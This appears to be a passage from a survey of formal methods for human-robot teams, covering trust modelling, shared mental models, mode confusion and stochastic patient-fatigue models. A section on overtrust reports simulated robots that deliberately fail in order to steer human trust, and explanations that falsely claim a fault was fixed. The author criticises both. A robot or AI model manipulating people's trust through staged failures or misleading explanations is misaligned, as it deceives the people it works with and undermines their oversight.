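| Transparency | 0.38 | 0.45 (0.37–0.52) | yes |
| Communication | 0.41 | 0.45 (0.37–0.52) | yes |
| Tendency to trust | 0.15 | 0.22 (0.14–0.30) | yes |
| Warmth | 0.34 | 0.45 (0.37–0.52) | no |
| Expertise | 0.14 | 0.27 (0.17–0.36) | no |
| Experience with robots | 0.06 | 0.22 (0.14–0.30) | no |
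| Share of collaborative tasks | 0.39 | 0.27 (0.15–0.38) | no |

The factors' order of importance in the simulation nearly matched their order in the meta-analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is encouraging, but Kalluri had also used the meta-analysis to set some of the simulation's parameters, so the comparison is not an independent test.

The simulation did much worse on the balance between losing and gaining trust. Kalluri gives the benchmark from the meta-analysis as a ratio of 1.50 between losses and gains, and each simulated failure counted 1.5 times as much as a success. Yet the total trust lost over a run averaged only 0.31 times the total gained. Kalluri attributes this to failures being rare when robots are reliable and to people having chances to regain trust. The rarity of failures cannot fully explain the low ratio, because it was still only 0.53 when robots were 30%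 reliable. If only successes and failures affected trust, it would have been about 3.5 (0.7 × 1.5 / 0.3). Something else in the simulation, perhaps the robots' messages, must be adding a lot of trust.

Kalluri started trust at 70 for a team with unreliable robots and at 20 for a team with reliable ones. The first team completed only 33% of its tasks, yet its average trust rose by 3 points to 73, the highest final level. The second completed 64% and its average trust rose by 18 points to 38, the lowest final level. It is worrying that trust rose at all with robots that failed most of the time, and we would need to study real teams to find out whether people respond the same way.

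### Trust in temporal-logic planning

A reward is a blunt way to describe a task that has firm rules. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the POMDP but describe the task in a temporal logic whose formulas can refer to the robot's belief about hidden states. For the robot with the bottle and the glass, one could require

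¬take_glass U (b(high) ≥ 0.75)

so that it leaves the glass alone until it is at least 75% sure that trust is high. In the illustration, one successful bottle is enough, since it raises the probability to 78%. After an intervention, the robot would have to find another way to build trust.

As in the logic of Alice and Bob, beliefs can take infinitely many values, which makes such formulas hard to check. Yu and colleagues consider only formulas that a run can satisfy in a finite number of steps, and report that their method worked in a driving simulator with 21 participants. These formulas constrain the robot's *estimate* of trust, so if the fitted model is wrong, the robot can satisfy the formula and still reach for the glass in front of someone who doesn't trust it at all.

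An earlier system avoids this problem by keeping trust out of what it guarantees. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, have several robots visit a set of places while one person supervises them. They divide the map into cells and state the task in LTL:

- F goal, for every goal: some robot eventually visits it.
- G (sees_obstacle → ¬X enter_obstacle): a robot that sees an obstacle does not move into its cell at the next step.
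- G (robot_near → ¬X drive_on): a robot that comes near another one waits or plans a new route before driving on.

To find a route that satisfies the task, the system gives a model checker the claim that no such route exists. Any counterexample the checker finds is such a route.

The system estimates the person's trust in each robot from the robot's performance and faults, the person's workload, the times they take over, and occasional ratings. It assigns more goals to robots that the person trusts more, and when trust in a robot has risen enough, that robot suggests that the person draw a route for it, such as a short cut through a narrow gap that the cautious automatic planner would avoid. Taking over is therefore a sign of trust in this system, whereas it was a sign of distrust in Chen and colleagues' table task, so a trust variable fitted to one job could predict the opposite of what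 happens in another.

Wang and colleagues prove that some robot eventually reaches every goal. The proof assumes that:

- a path free of obstacles connects any two free cells
- robots can communicate over more than the width of a cell
- the person takes control only when a robot asks, and gives it back after a finite time
- every robot keeps acting.

The main danger is that robots that block one another keep swapping goals and never reach any. To prevent this, robots that meet give priority to the lowest-numbered of their current goals. Another robot can take over that goal only if it has fewer steps left to reach it. The number of steps can't shrink forever, so a robot reaches the goal, and the same argument then applies to the next goal.

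None of these assumptions requires the trust estimate to be accurate. This is useful because the estimate measures a robot's performance partly by its share of the goals the team has reached. A robot with more goals to visit can therefore earn more trust and receive still more goals, even if all the robots are identical. The resulting division of work may be poor, but every goal is still reached eventually. A designer only has to make sure that changes in trust never move a goal back and forth between robots in a way the proof rules out.

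### How far can the robot depend on the person?

Trust can also run from robot to human, since a robot that relies on someone needs to estimate whether they will do their part. Marossi's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Communicating Trust-based Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams*, gives a small example from a simulated search for disaster victims. The robot scores the person's competence and willingness from −1 to 1 for each type of task. If the person claims to have searched a room and the robot trusts them, it crosses the room off its list. Otherwise it searches the room itself.

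Marossi set the scores' step sizes by hand (0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the event) instead of fitting them to data. The robot also tracks how confident it is in its own scores, and believes the person by default when its confidence is low. Erratic behaviour lowers its confidence, so the robot can become *more* likely to believe an unpredictable person. In an experiment with 40 people, those who saw a visual summary of the robot's scores trusted it more and were more satisfied. This result is about the effect of the display and doesn't show whether the robot judged its partners correctly.

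### Robots that win more trust than they deserve

If people step in less when they trust the robot, making trust itself the goal can increase losses when the robot is likely to fail. In the earlier example with the bottle and the glass, if the robot drops the glass nine times out of ten and loses 9 points each time it does, being allowed to take the glass is worth −7.8 points on average. The expected loss on the glass is 3.9 points if the robot starts with it, but 4.7 if the robot first wins the person's trust with the bottle, because the person is then less likely to step in.

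Chen and colleagues simulated a similar robot, with the same 90% chance of dropping the glass, that could also fail on purpose. Under the policy that maximised the team's score, the robot reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would trust it less and rescue the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The difference is fairly small, and these experiments did not test either policy with human participants.

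Deliberate failure is a strange way for a robot to communicate its limits. Chen and colleagues justify it partly by the fact that their robot arm cannot speak, but a warning light would convey the same information without the robot dropping anything. Their model also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who realised it was failing on purpose might stop believing its successes as well.

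A robot's messages can also make people trust it too much. In the delivery experiment, a successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so letting it deliver alone earned 12.5 points on average, while steering it by hand always earned 30. Judged by these points alone, people who trusted the robot trusted it too much, and a message that kept their trust high kept them choosing the worse option. The long explanations, which were best at restoring trust, said that staff had fixed the fault or were fixing it, but the success rate did not change. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive or shift blame, and the same rule should apply to explanations and promises. They plan to use their model to manage trust in real time, so the choice of what to reward the planner for will matter a great deal.

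One remedy, which Chen and colleagues use, is to reward what the team achieves rather than trust itself. This is not enough if the model omits the robot's mistakes. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner assumes that the robot's map is correct, so in its model the supervisor can stop watching without harm. They suggest adding a small chance that an unwatched robot fails, with a large penalty for failure, so that the best policy no longer aims for complete trust. A designer could also apply the PRTL* requirement against overtrust to the robot's estimate of trust.

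All of these remedies depend on the robot knowing how reliable it is. In the simulation, it knew it would drop the glass nine times out of ten. A robot that wrongly expected to succeed would take the bottles first, win the person's trust, and then drop the glass without the person stepping in.

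## Checking whether person and robot understand the task in the same way

Teammates can share a goal, trust one another and still leave part of the job undone. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) imagine two people at a disaster site, each searching an area with a robot. Both hear of a third area, but they are busy and each assumes that the other will take it. Nobody would have searched it if one of the robots, which knows what both people are doing, had not done so itself.

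The problem was in these people's mental models of who was doing what, not in their goals or their trust. If teams usually fail this way, we should verify that the members' mental models agree.

Research on human teams provides some support for this view. In a field study, Lim and Klein (2006) found that the similarity and the accuracy of members' mental models, both of the task and of the teamwork, predicted how well a team performed. Accuracy needs separate attention because teammates can share the same mistaken model.

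### How similar is similar enough?

Consider an invented robot arm that holds up a table top while a person works on it. The person knows two modes, and a button that switches between them:

- **Hold.** The arm is locked and can bear weight.
- **Guide.** The arm moves wherever the person pushes it.

The arm also has a third mode, Standby, which the person has never heard of. If nobody touches the arm for ten seconds in Guide, it enters Standby, putting its brakes on and switching its motors off to save power. Pressing the button then returns it to Guide.

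To say how well the person understands the arm, one needs a measure of agreement. The best-known formal definition comes from Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011) restate and extend it in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*. A group shares a model M to the extent θ, with respect to a set of questions Q, if every member A has a mental model M_A such that

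SO(M, M_A, Q) = 1 and Agr(M, M_A, Q) ≥ θ

SO stands for subject overlap, and a value of 1 means that the member's model covers every question in Q. Agr measures how closely the member's answers match those of M. The models are therefore "similar enough" when every member has an answer to every question in Q and enough of those answers match M's. This requirement is reasonable because Q includes only the questions that matter. As Jonker and colleagues point out, a firefighter does not need to know the details of the injuries that an ambulance crew is treating.

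For the arm, let M be the way the machine really works, and let Q contain five questions:

| Question | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the arm give way under weight in Hold? | no | no |
| Does it give way in Guide? | yes | yes |
| What does the button do in Hold? | switches to Guide | switches to Guide |
| What does the button do in Guide? | switches to Hold | switches to Hold |
| What happens after ten seconds without a touch in Guide? | the arm locks | nothing |

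If agreement is measured as the share of matching answers, the person scores 80%, even though their one wrong answer could make the table top fall.

The extended definition lets a designer give more weight to what matters. It divides the model into components m and adds up how well the team shares each one:

U(M) = Σ w_m · U(m), where the weights w_m add up to 1

If the fifth question is its own component and carries half the weight, the person's score drops to 50%. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Jonker and colleagues argue that the right weights depend on the task, the surroundings and the team.

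The definition compares each member with M, not with the other members, so two people who each match M on 90% of the questions may match each other on only 80%. M also does not have to be true, so two operators who both believe in the two-mode arm share that model completely.

In a pilot experiment, Jonker and colleagues had teams of three software agents collect coloured blocks in a set order. One team exchanged no messages, one reported where the blocks were, one reported what each agent intended to do, and one reported both. The last team was the fastest. When all six blocks had different colours, reporting only one kind of information was no better than sending no messages. This suggests that an agent needs to know both where a block is and whether another agent is already fetching it. Jonker and colleagues varied what the agents told one another but did not calculate θ, so the experiment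 does not show that teams with a higher θ are faster.

### A memory that robots share

An outside observer can use a number like θ to judge a team, but a robot also needs something it can store and use. *Shared Mental Models to Support Distributed Human-Robot Teaming in Space* (Gervits, Fong and Scheutz) describes a framework for this. The robot keeps logical statements about the equipment, the task, the team's members and how they interact. For example, it records what each agent can do and perceive, along with that agent's knowledge and goals.

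Two kinds of process work on these statements. Update processes keep them current, with rules such as

located(A, room) → occupied(room)

Control processes use them to decide what to do. If a robot finishes a job while its radio link is down, one rule makes the robot save its report and send it when the link returns.

In the framework, the robots synchronise their stores, so each should know whatever the others know. There is no threshold like θ, and "similar enough" means identical. Robots that read the same memory also avoid the endless exchange of confirmations that makes common belief hard for people. If a broken connection leaves their copies different, they need a rule to settle the conflict, such as keeping the newer entry.

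Nobody can synchronise a person's beliefs with the robot's, so the robot has to work them out from what the person says and does, and it may get this wrong. The framework can record "the person believes the arm is locked", but it cannot ensure that the record is correct.

### Searching for mode confusion

Aviation researchers have developed a stricter test of shared understanding than a percentage. *Mode confusion* happens when an operator loses track of which mode a machine is in and the machine then does something they do not expect. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review methods for finding mode confusion before it causes an accident.

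One of these methods needs a model of the machine and a simpler model of what the operator thinks the machine does. A model checker runs both on the same inputs and searches for a state in which they no longer match.

A well-known case is the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, which can climb in several modes, for example at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. If altitude capture is armed, the autopilot should level off at the altitude the pilots have chosen. A pilot who wrongly believes capture is armed may let the aircraft climb into another aircraft's airspace. Bolton and colleagues report that John Rushby and others gave a model checker a model of the autopilot and an abstract model of the pilot's understanding of it, and reproduced conditions that lead to such violations. Asaf Degani, Michael Heymann and others made similar comparisons for a cruise control and an automatic landing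 system.

The same method works for the robot arm. Suppose both models start in Hold, and the person changes their mind about the mode only when they press the button. With three real modes and two imagined ones there are six combinations, and the search reaches all of them:

| Real mode | Mode the person has in mind | Under weight, the arm… | The person expects it to… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | stays | stay |
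| Guide | Guide | gives way | give way |
| Standby | Guide | stays | give way |
| Guide | Hold | gives way | stay |
| Hold | Guide | stays | give way |
| Standby | Hold | stays | stay |

In three of the six, the person is wrong about what happens next. Two of these are only a nuisance, because the arm is locked when the person wants to move it. The dangerous one breaks the property

G (expects_locked → locked)

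and the checker returns this counterexample:

1. The arm is in Hold. The person presses the button, and the arm goes into Guide.
2. The person moves the table top into place and looks for a screwdriver. After ten seconds, the arm goes into Standby.
3. The person presses the button to lock the arm. The arm wakes up in Guide.
4. The person leans on the table top, and it gives way.

The problem can be fixed without teaching people that Standby is a third mode. To them, Standby is the same as Hold, because in both the arm is locked and the button switches it to Guide. They can keep thinking in two modes and learn one extra rule, that an untouched arm in Guide goes into Hold by itself. They also need to notice when this happens, so suppose the brakes make a loud click. The search then reaches only three combinations (Hold and Hold, Guide and Guide, Standby and Hold), and the person's prediction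 is right in all of them.

Researchers have automated this simplification. In Heymann and Degani's method, an analyst first decides which groups of states the operator must be able to tell apart, and an algorithm then merges states within each group as far as it can without creating a mismatch. Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur removed the need for an analyst to define these groups. The result is the smallest mental model that is still safe. A designer can use it as a specification of what training must teach and what the machine must show.

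The display deserves a check of its own. In another case that Bolton and colleagues describe, an infusion pump was supposed to show one of three messages exactly when it was delivering medicine:

G (infusing ↔ (message1 ∨ message2 ∨ message3))

The check failed because pressing a function key could replace the message while the medicine was still flowing. This test includes no operator, so it shows only that the nurse could be misled.

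Other researchers start from what people know about reaching their goals instead of how they picture the machine. Jan Bredereke applied this to telephones. Someone who has learned from all their earlier calls that they can put any caller on hold might put one person on hold, ring the emergency services for advice, and then try to switch back. Some phones do not allow emergency calls to go on hold, so the caller cannot pass the advice on.

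Checking two models together takes more computation than checking one. A machine with a thousand states and a mental model with a hundred could produce 100,000 combinations, and Bolton and colleagues note that the models so far have been fairly simple. Checking is harder still when a robot takes part in the job, because the person has to predict a whole plan, not just what a button does.

### Acting as expected, or explaining why not

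For whole plans, Chakraborti and colleagues say the robot should have two separate models, one of the person's abilities and goals, among other things, and one of how the person pictures the robot. The robot can use the second model to work out what the person expects it to do. If it had planned something else, it can change its plan or correct the person's picture.

Changing the plan is *explicable planning*, which Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot used while its supervisor's trust was low. A common way to write the trade-off is to choose the plan π that minimises

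c(π, M_R) + α · d(π, π_H)

Here M_R is the robot's own model of the task, c is the cost of the plan in that model, and π_H is the plan the person would expect. The distance d says how different the two plans are, and α says how much the robot should care. One simple distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

d(π, π_H) = 1 − (number of actions in both) / (number of actions in either)

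Suppose a robot has to fetch a table top, and the person expects it to pick up the table top, come through the near door and deliver it. The robot knows that the table top won't fit through that door unless it tilts it upright, which takes time.

| Plan | Cost in seconds | Distance from what the person expects |
|---|---|---|
| pick up, far door, deliver | 12 | 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 |
| pick up, tilt, near door, deliver | 18 | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |

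The far door has the lower total when α is 10 (17 against 20.5), and the near door does when α is 40 (28 against 32). The two plans tie when α is 24, so looking normal needs quite a high weight before the robot will spend six extra seconds on it.

This distance is crude because it counts every unexpected action equally. A person may be more surprised when the robot turns a table top on its side than when it uses another door. Measuring how surprised people are would give a better d, but the formula would then depend on which people were asked.

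The alternative is to take the cheaper route and explain it, which researchers call *model reconciliation*. Let M_H be the robot's estimate of the person's picture. The robot looks for the smallest set of corrections E, taken from its own model, that makes its plan the best one from the person's point of view:

c(π, M_H + E) = c*(M_H + E)

where c* is the lowest cost of any plan in the corrected picture. In M_H, the near door is wide enough and that route takes eight seconds, so the far door looks like a mistake. One correction is enough: "The top doesn't fit through the near door lying flat." The person can now see that the near door would take 18 seconds and the far door 12. They may also be wrong about the robot's battery or its top speed, but the robot does not need to mention either.

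Either approach gives a verifier something to check, for example

G (starts_plan → (d ≤ 0.3 ∨ explained))

so that the robot never begins a surprising plan without an explanation.

Both methods assume that the robot's model is correct. If someone widened the near door last week, the robot's explanation replaces the person's true belief with a false one. A good explanation therefore has to let the person respond, and the robot has to be able to accept a correction.

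### Does agreement make teams better?

Cross-training is an old method for human teams, in which members swap jobs to learn what the others need. In 2013, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah adapted it for a person and a robot arm, which swapped roles while learning a joint plan. They compared this with training in which the person kept one role and rated the robot's actions, and reported that swapping roles led to closer mental models and smoother teamwork. The closer agreement may explain the smoother teamwork, but so may the better teaching, since demonstrating the robot's job gives it much more information than rating its actions. The method suits jobs with few roles and a stable routine, but would be hard to use with an astronaut and a rover, which can't easily do each other's jobs.

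In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested the shared memory described above. Each participant, in a virtual spacecraft, marked the positions of rocks on a map as a rover on Mars reported them. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in three wings of the spacecraft kept breaking, and the participant had to find each damaged tube and shut it off before one of two robots could repair it. The robots shared a memory in one condition, while in the other each had its own and learned about the other robot only if the participant told it.

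| | Separate memories | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Time the team kept going | 516 s | 689 s |
| Accuracy on the map | 63% | 81% |
| Score (time × accuracy) | 5.60 | 9.51 |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Participants' workload was about the same in both conditions, as in an earlier study in which Gervits and colleagues simulated the robots' abilities.

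These are large effects, but the analysis includes only 13 people in each condition. Of the 36 recruits, it leaves out two because of technical problems and eight for not following the instructions. Those eight were identified by a very short run or a score of zero on the map, but run length and map score are also what the experiment measured. If more of the eight came from one condition than the other, leaving them out could have changed the result.

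Gervits and colleagues gave the two robots a shared model but left the person's beliefs to future work. They attribute the gain to less time lost in moving, because robots with separate memories often ended up in the same wing and each move to another wing took about 30 seconds. They argue that this differs from earlier findings that communication helps, because their robots did not send each other messages. The difference seems small, since a shared memory does the same job as a constant exchange of messages. A third condition, with robots that radio each other their positions, would show whether the framework adds anything. The experiment is good evidence that robots should know where the other robots are, but it provides no evidence about agreement between robots and people.

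*Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) focuses on the person's understanding. Eighty people, recruited online, chose where to place food and a generator in a flooded city. Two AI agents each suggested a location and supplied a map of the hazards. The two maps were always identical for half the participants and could conflict for the other half. In each half, 20 of the 40 people read an explanation of how the agents processed information and how their maps might differ.

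People who read the explanation decided faster, looked up less information and agreed with the agents more often. When the maps conflicted, they also reported less effort, but people without the explanation made better decisions on average. When the maps were identical, the explanation did not affect the quality of decisions.

Narayanan and Feigh suggest that people without an explanation saw the conflict and became more vigilant, while people with one had an "illusion of understanding". They add that people with the explanation improved by about 1.0 point per task over the 12 tasks, compared with 0.6 for people without it. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.4, so this is weak evidence that the group with the explanation would have overtaken the other. The explanation made people agree with the agents more, but it did not make them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

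If two agents always agree, the person has no disagreement to alert them to a mistake. In six of the 12 tasks, the identical maps were wrong, and the participant had no correct map to compare them with. When the maps conflicted, one of them was right.

These results suggest that "more agreement" is too simple a target, though they don't mean that teammates should misunderstand one another. A person needs to correctly understand the few things their next action depends on, and to have enough doubt to look again when something seems odd.

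### Can anyone know what the person has in mind?

Nobody can directly observe what a person thinks, so every check in this section can only use a researcher's model of it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) follows the psychologist Donald Norman in separating the user's mental model of a system from the researcher's model of that mental model.

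Researchers find out how a person understands the task by watching them or asking them. However, workload, stress and tiredness also affect what people do, and their answers depend on how well they understand their own thinking. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes the usual procedure as drawing out the concepts a person uses, then calculating how far people share them. In one technique, people rate how similar each pair of concepts is. With 15 concepts, that makes 105 ratings, which is too many to give during a physical task such as holding a table top.

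Asking a question can also change the answer. A person who is asked "What does the arm do if you leave it alone for ten seconds?" learns that the arm does something. This makes the question a poor measure of what the person already believed, though fairly good training. Researchers can only ask about what they have thought of, so a belief that no engineer would think of is likely to stay hidden.

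The person's mental model also may not resemble a small state machine. Bolton and colleagues cite Norman's view that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for their owners to "run", with no firm boundaries. Some wrong models still work. Andrews and colleagues repeat Norman's example of people who misunderstand a calculator and press its clear key many more times than necessary, but still get the right answers.

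People's sense that they share an understanding with their team can also change over time. *Tracking individual trajectories of perceived shared mental models* followed people for 12 weeks. Some felt throughout that they and their team understood the work in the same way, and some never did. For others, the feeling grew or declined before it settled, or rose and then fell again. The study measured people's impressions of agreement rather than actual agreement, but a single measurement at the start of a project would have missed most of these patterns.

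A checker can handle part of this problem by trying many possible mental models, just as it tries many possible human actions. Denis Javaux's work, which Bolton and colleagues also review, shows how to choose some of them. He started with an operator who knew everything necessary and let knowledge fade if the operator rarely used it. The faded model led to mode confusion with an autopilot, but only in rare conditions, so an operator tested on an ordinary day would have passed.

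It is better to test whether the person knows enough to use the robot arm safely than to try to discover their whole mental model. The smallest safe model contains two modes and one rule, so the engineer only has to find out whether the person knows that rule and hears the click. The engineer can test this by watching what people do after the arm has locked itself, without asking them anything.

Listening for the click also works after the machine changes. If a software update shortens the delay from ten seconds to five, a person who has learned to count to ten will be wrong.

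## Modelling people's chance behaviour, fatigue and errors

Someone can understand the robot arm perfectly and still let the table top slip because they are tired. A model of their beliefs would not capture this. Some engineers therefore model only what people do, how often, and how their bodies limit them, and leave out their reasons.

Modelling people's behaviour with probabilities is practical because a hospital can count how often patients stop in a corridor and measure how quickly they tire, even though nobody can see why they stop. Many requirements don't depend on the reason either. If a robot has to bring a patient to the doctor within five minutes, it loses the same time whether the patient stops out of distrust or to tie a shoelace. However, past frequencies may no longer apply once something changes people's minds, such as a new explanation from the robot.

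### A patient who walks, rests and faints

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have developed this approach for robots that guide patients and help staff in hospitals. They model people as *stochastic hybrid automata*. Such an automaton switches between a few activities. During each activity, quantities such as fatigue change continuously (the "hybrid" part), and chance decides some of the switches (the "stochastic" part). A patient who follows a robot can be in three states:

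- **Standing.** Fatigue falls. When told to start, the patient obeys with a fixed probability and otherwise stays put. They may also set off unprompted.
- **Walking.** Fatigue rises. The patient may ignore an instruction to stop, or stop without one.
- **Fainted.** Fatigue has reached its maximum, and the mission fails.

Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, describe fatigue on a scale from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted):

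- walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀) · e^(−λt)
- resting: F(t) = F₀ · e^(−μt)

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the current activity, and t is the time since then. A walking patient loses the same share of their remaining strength every second, and a resting patient loses the same share of their remaining fatigue. The rates λ and μ set how fast this happens. For a young, healthy patient, both are 0.005 per second, so five minutes of walking raise fatigue from 0 to 0.78, and five minutes of rest then lower it to 0.17.

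In the walking equation, F never reaches 1, so the modeller has to choose the value that counts as exhaustion. Lestingi and colleagues say this patient can walk for about 23 minutes, which is when F reaches 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, the patient would faint after about 15 minutes.

The model treats the patient's unprompted choices, called "free will", as random. At every sensor reading, it draws a random number, and the patient starts or stops walking if the number is above a threshold. Suppose the chance of this is 5% per reading and there is one reading per second. The patient then walks for 30 seconds without stopping about 21% of the time. With two readings per second, this drops to about 5%. An engineer who installs a faster sensor therefore has to raise the threshold, or the modelled patient will start and stop more often even though the real patient's behaviour hasn't changed.

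### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Because fatigue is continuous, this model has infinitely many states, and a checker cannot check them one by one. Exhaustive methods exist for hybrid models, but a review by Bolton and colleagues puts their limit at about half a dozen continuous variables. *Statistical model checking* instead simulates the model many times and counts how often the property holds.

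The result is a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true probability in, say, 95% of cases. The Milan group's tool, Uppaal, runs simulations until the interval is narrow enough, for example five percentage points either side of its midpoint. The number of runs needed depends on the probability being estimated. If the first 29 runs all succeed, the tool can stop and report 90–100%, because a mission with a 90% chance of success would succeed 29 times in a row less than one time in 20. One mission with about a 43% chance of success needed 395 runs. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

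Unlike SPIN's exhaustive search of the astronaut's day, a set of simulations may never take an unlikely branch. If a mission goes badly wrong once in 1,000 runs, a set of 395 runs has about a two in three chance of missing the problem. Each simulation also has to end, so the property needs a deadline, such as "the patient arrives within five minutes" rather than "the patient eventually arrives". However, simulation gives engineers an estimate for models that are too large or complicated to search completely.

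Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used the method on a robot that leads a patient down an endless hallway, starting and stopping at random. The chance that the patient passes out while the robot is moving was negligible for the first five minutes but exceeded 90% after two hours. The robot's program did not account for the patient's fatigue. Lestingi and colleagues concluded that the robot should stop when the patient gets too tired and wait for them to recover.

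### Changing the plan when the patient gets tired

The model in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios* includes such a rule. A controller tells robot and patient to stop when fatigue exceeds 0.9 and lets them continue when it has fallen to 0.3. The robot has to lead one patient to a doctor's office, and Lestingi and colleagues estimated its chance of success with three different patients:

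| Patient | Walking speed | Exhausted after | Chance of arriving | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 18 cm/s | 23 min | 72–82% | 300 s |
| Older, healthy | 8 cm/s | 14 min | 80–90% | 300 s |
| Severe respiratory disease | 5 cm/s | 4.6 min | under 10% | 1,000 s |

The older patient does better than the young one despite being slower and tiring sooner. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to sampling error.

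The result for the third patient is more useful because it shows that the rule preventing fainting also makes the mission almost impossible to finish on time. In one simulated run, the patient rested from 200 to 1,200 seconds and had to stop again at 1,400 seconds, before reaching the office.

If the chance of success is too low, the designer can give the robot fewer tasks, change the order in which it serves people, or choose a different robot. The designer can also change the fatigue limits. This patient recovers at a rate of μ = 0.001, so resting from a fatigue level of 0.9 to 0.3 takes about 18 minutes and allows 78 seconds of walking. Resting only to 0.6 takes just under seven minutes and allows 55 seconds. The patient would then spend 12% of the time walking instead of 7%, and so would arrive sooner, but would be more tired throughout. The designer should probably provide a wheelchair,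 as a human porter would.

Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, allow for differences between people in the same group. Whenever someone starts to walk or rest, the model draws a new rate of tiring or recovery from a normal distribution. In one mission, the robot takes a patient to a waiting room, follows a doctor to a cupboard and back to fetch tools, and then brings the patient to the doctor. The chance of finishing depends strongly on the deadline:

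| Deadline | Predicted chance of success | Observed share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 s | 93% | 100% |
| 350 s | 71% | 60% |
| 300 s | 42% | 40% |

The predictions show that a designer would be wrong to promise this service within five minutes. The observations come from trials with a real robot and virtual people, whom an operator could stop or start from a keyboard. Lestingi and colleagues point out that the programs for the virtual people came directly from the same automata as the predictions. The trials therefore provide some evidence about the model of the robot and its battery, but very little about the model of the person.

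They also looked at 27 published descriptions of service robots that fell within their aims, and could express 24 of them. The cases they could not cover included comforting children and helping patients recover mental abilities after a stroke, which is unsurprising because the model does not represent thoughts or feelings. It can represent rivalry, at least as outward behaviour. In *Formal Modeling and Verification of Multi-Robot Interactive Scenarios in Service Settings*, Lestingi, Sbrolli and colleagues (2022) added people who compete with a robot for the same object, and let the designer prepare a different plan for each outcome.

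### Learning the human automaton

At first, an engineer had to write the automaton by hand. The Milan group has since added learning techniques to its framework, which can use records of what people do to improve the model of the person.

*Model learning* can also start from psychology. Researchers have for years used cognitive architectures, programs that simulate human perception, memory and decisions, to study both correct behaviour and errors. According to *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications*, two of the best known, SOAR and ACT-R, are unsuitable for formal verification because they lack a formal semantics, a precise mathematical definition of what their programs mean.

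*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) gets around this by treating the cognitive model as a black box and learning a finite automaton from it, using an algorithm called L*:

1. The algorithm feeds the cognitive model sequences of events and records its responses.
2. It builds an automaton that gives the same responses.
3. It looks for a sequence on which the two differ. If it finds one, it uses this counterexample to refine the automaton.

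A second program then uses the automaton to work out when the machine should intervene. The learned automaton is only an approximation, because a cognitive model can do things that no finite automaton can reproduce. It is also learned from the cognitive model, so it copies that model's errors. If the cognitive model reacts to an alarm in half a second and real drivers take two seconds, more learning will only bring the automaton closer to the wrong reaction time.

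### Generating human errors

Random stops are a mild form of misbehaviour. People also press the wrong button or forget a step. An engineer who lists such errors from memory will leave some out, so it is safer to describe the correct procedure and have a program generate the errors.

Matthew Bolton and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, leaving out a necessary action, from errors of commission, doing something inappropriate. Bolton has turned this distinction into a method that uses task models, which divide a job into activities and individual actions. The modelled person can skip, repeat or replace actions, up to a maximum number of errors, and a model checker searches all the resulting runs.

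For example, suppose a worker has to tighten a screw inside a robot's work area. The correct procedure has four steps: press stop, reach in and tighten the screw, withdraw the hand, and press start. The property to check is

G (hand_inside → stopped)

Now generate every run in which the worker skips one step, repeats one step, or swaps two neighbouring steps. There are 11 of them, and five break the property:

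- The worker skips "press stop" and reaches into a moving robot.
- The worker skips "withdraw" and presses start with a hand inside.
- The worker reaches in before pressing stop.
- The worker pulls back too early, reaches in again, and presses start.
- The worker presses start before withdrawing.

A sensor that blocks the start button while a hand is inside removes three of these. In the other two, the worker reaches in while the robot is moving, so the robot also has to stop when it detects a hand. The engineer can find both fixes without knowing whether the worker was careless, tired or in a hurry.

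Limiting the number of errors in the model greatly reduces the number of possible runs. If a person can perform, skip or repeat each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible runs, but only 801 have at most two errors. A proof that assumes this limit doesn't cover a worker who makes a third error, which is a concern because one mistake often leads to another.

Bolton tried the method on a radiation therapy machine. A generated error exposed a potential problem, which a design change prevented. Mehrnoosh Askarpour and colleagues applied the same idea to factory robots that share a workspace with people, adding operators' errors to a safety analysis method called SAFER-HRC. They model the visible form of an error but not its mental cause. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* reports that the extended model helped to find hazardous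 situations that nobody had recognised before. This is a good reason to include errors, but the number of new hazards doesn't measure the danger, since some may require an error that almost nobody makes. Later versions of the Milan group's hospital model therefore let the designer set how likely each type of error is.

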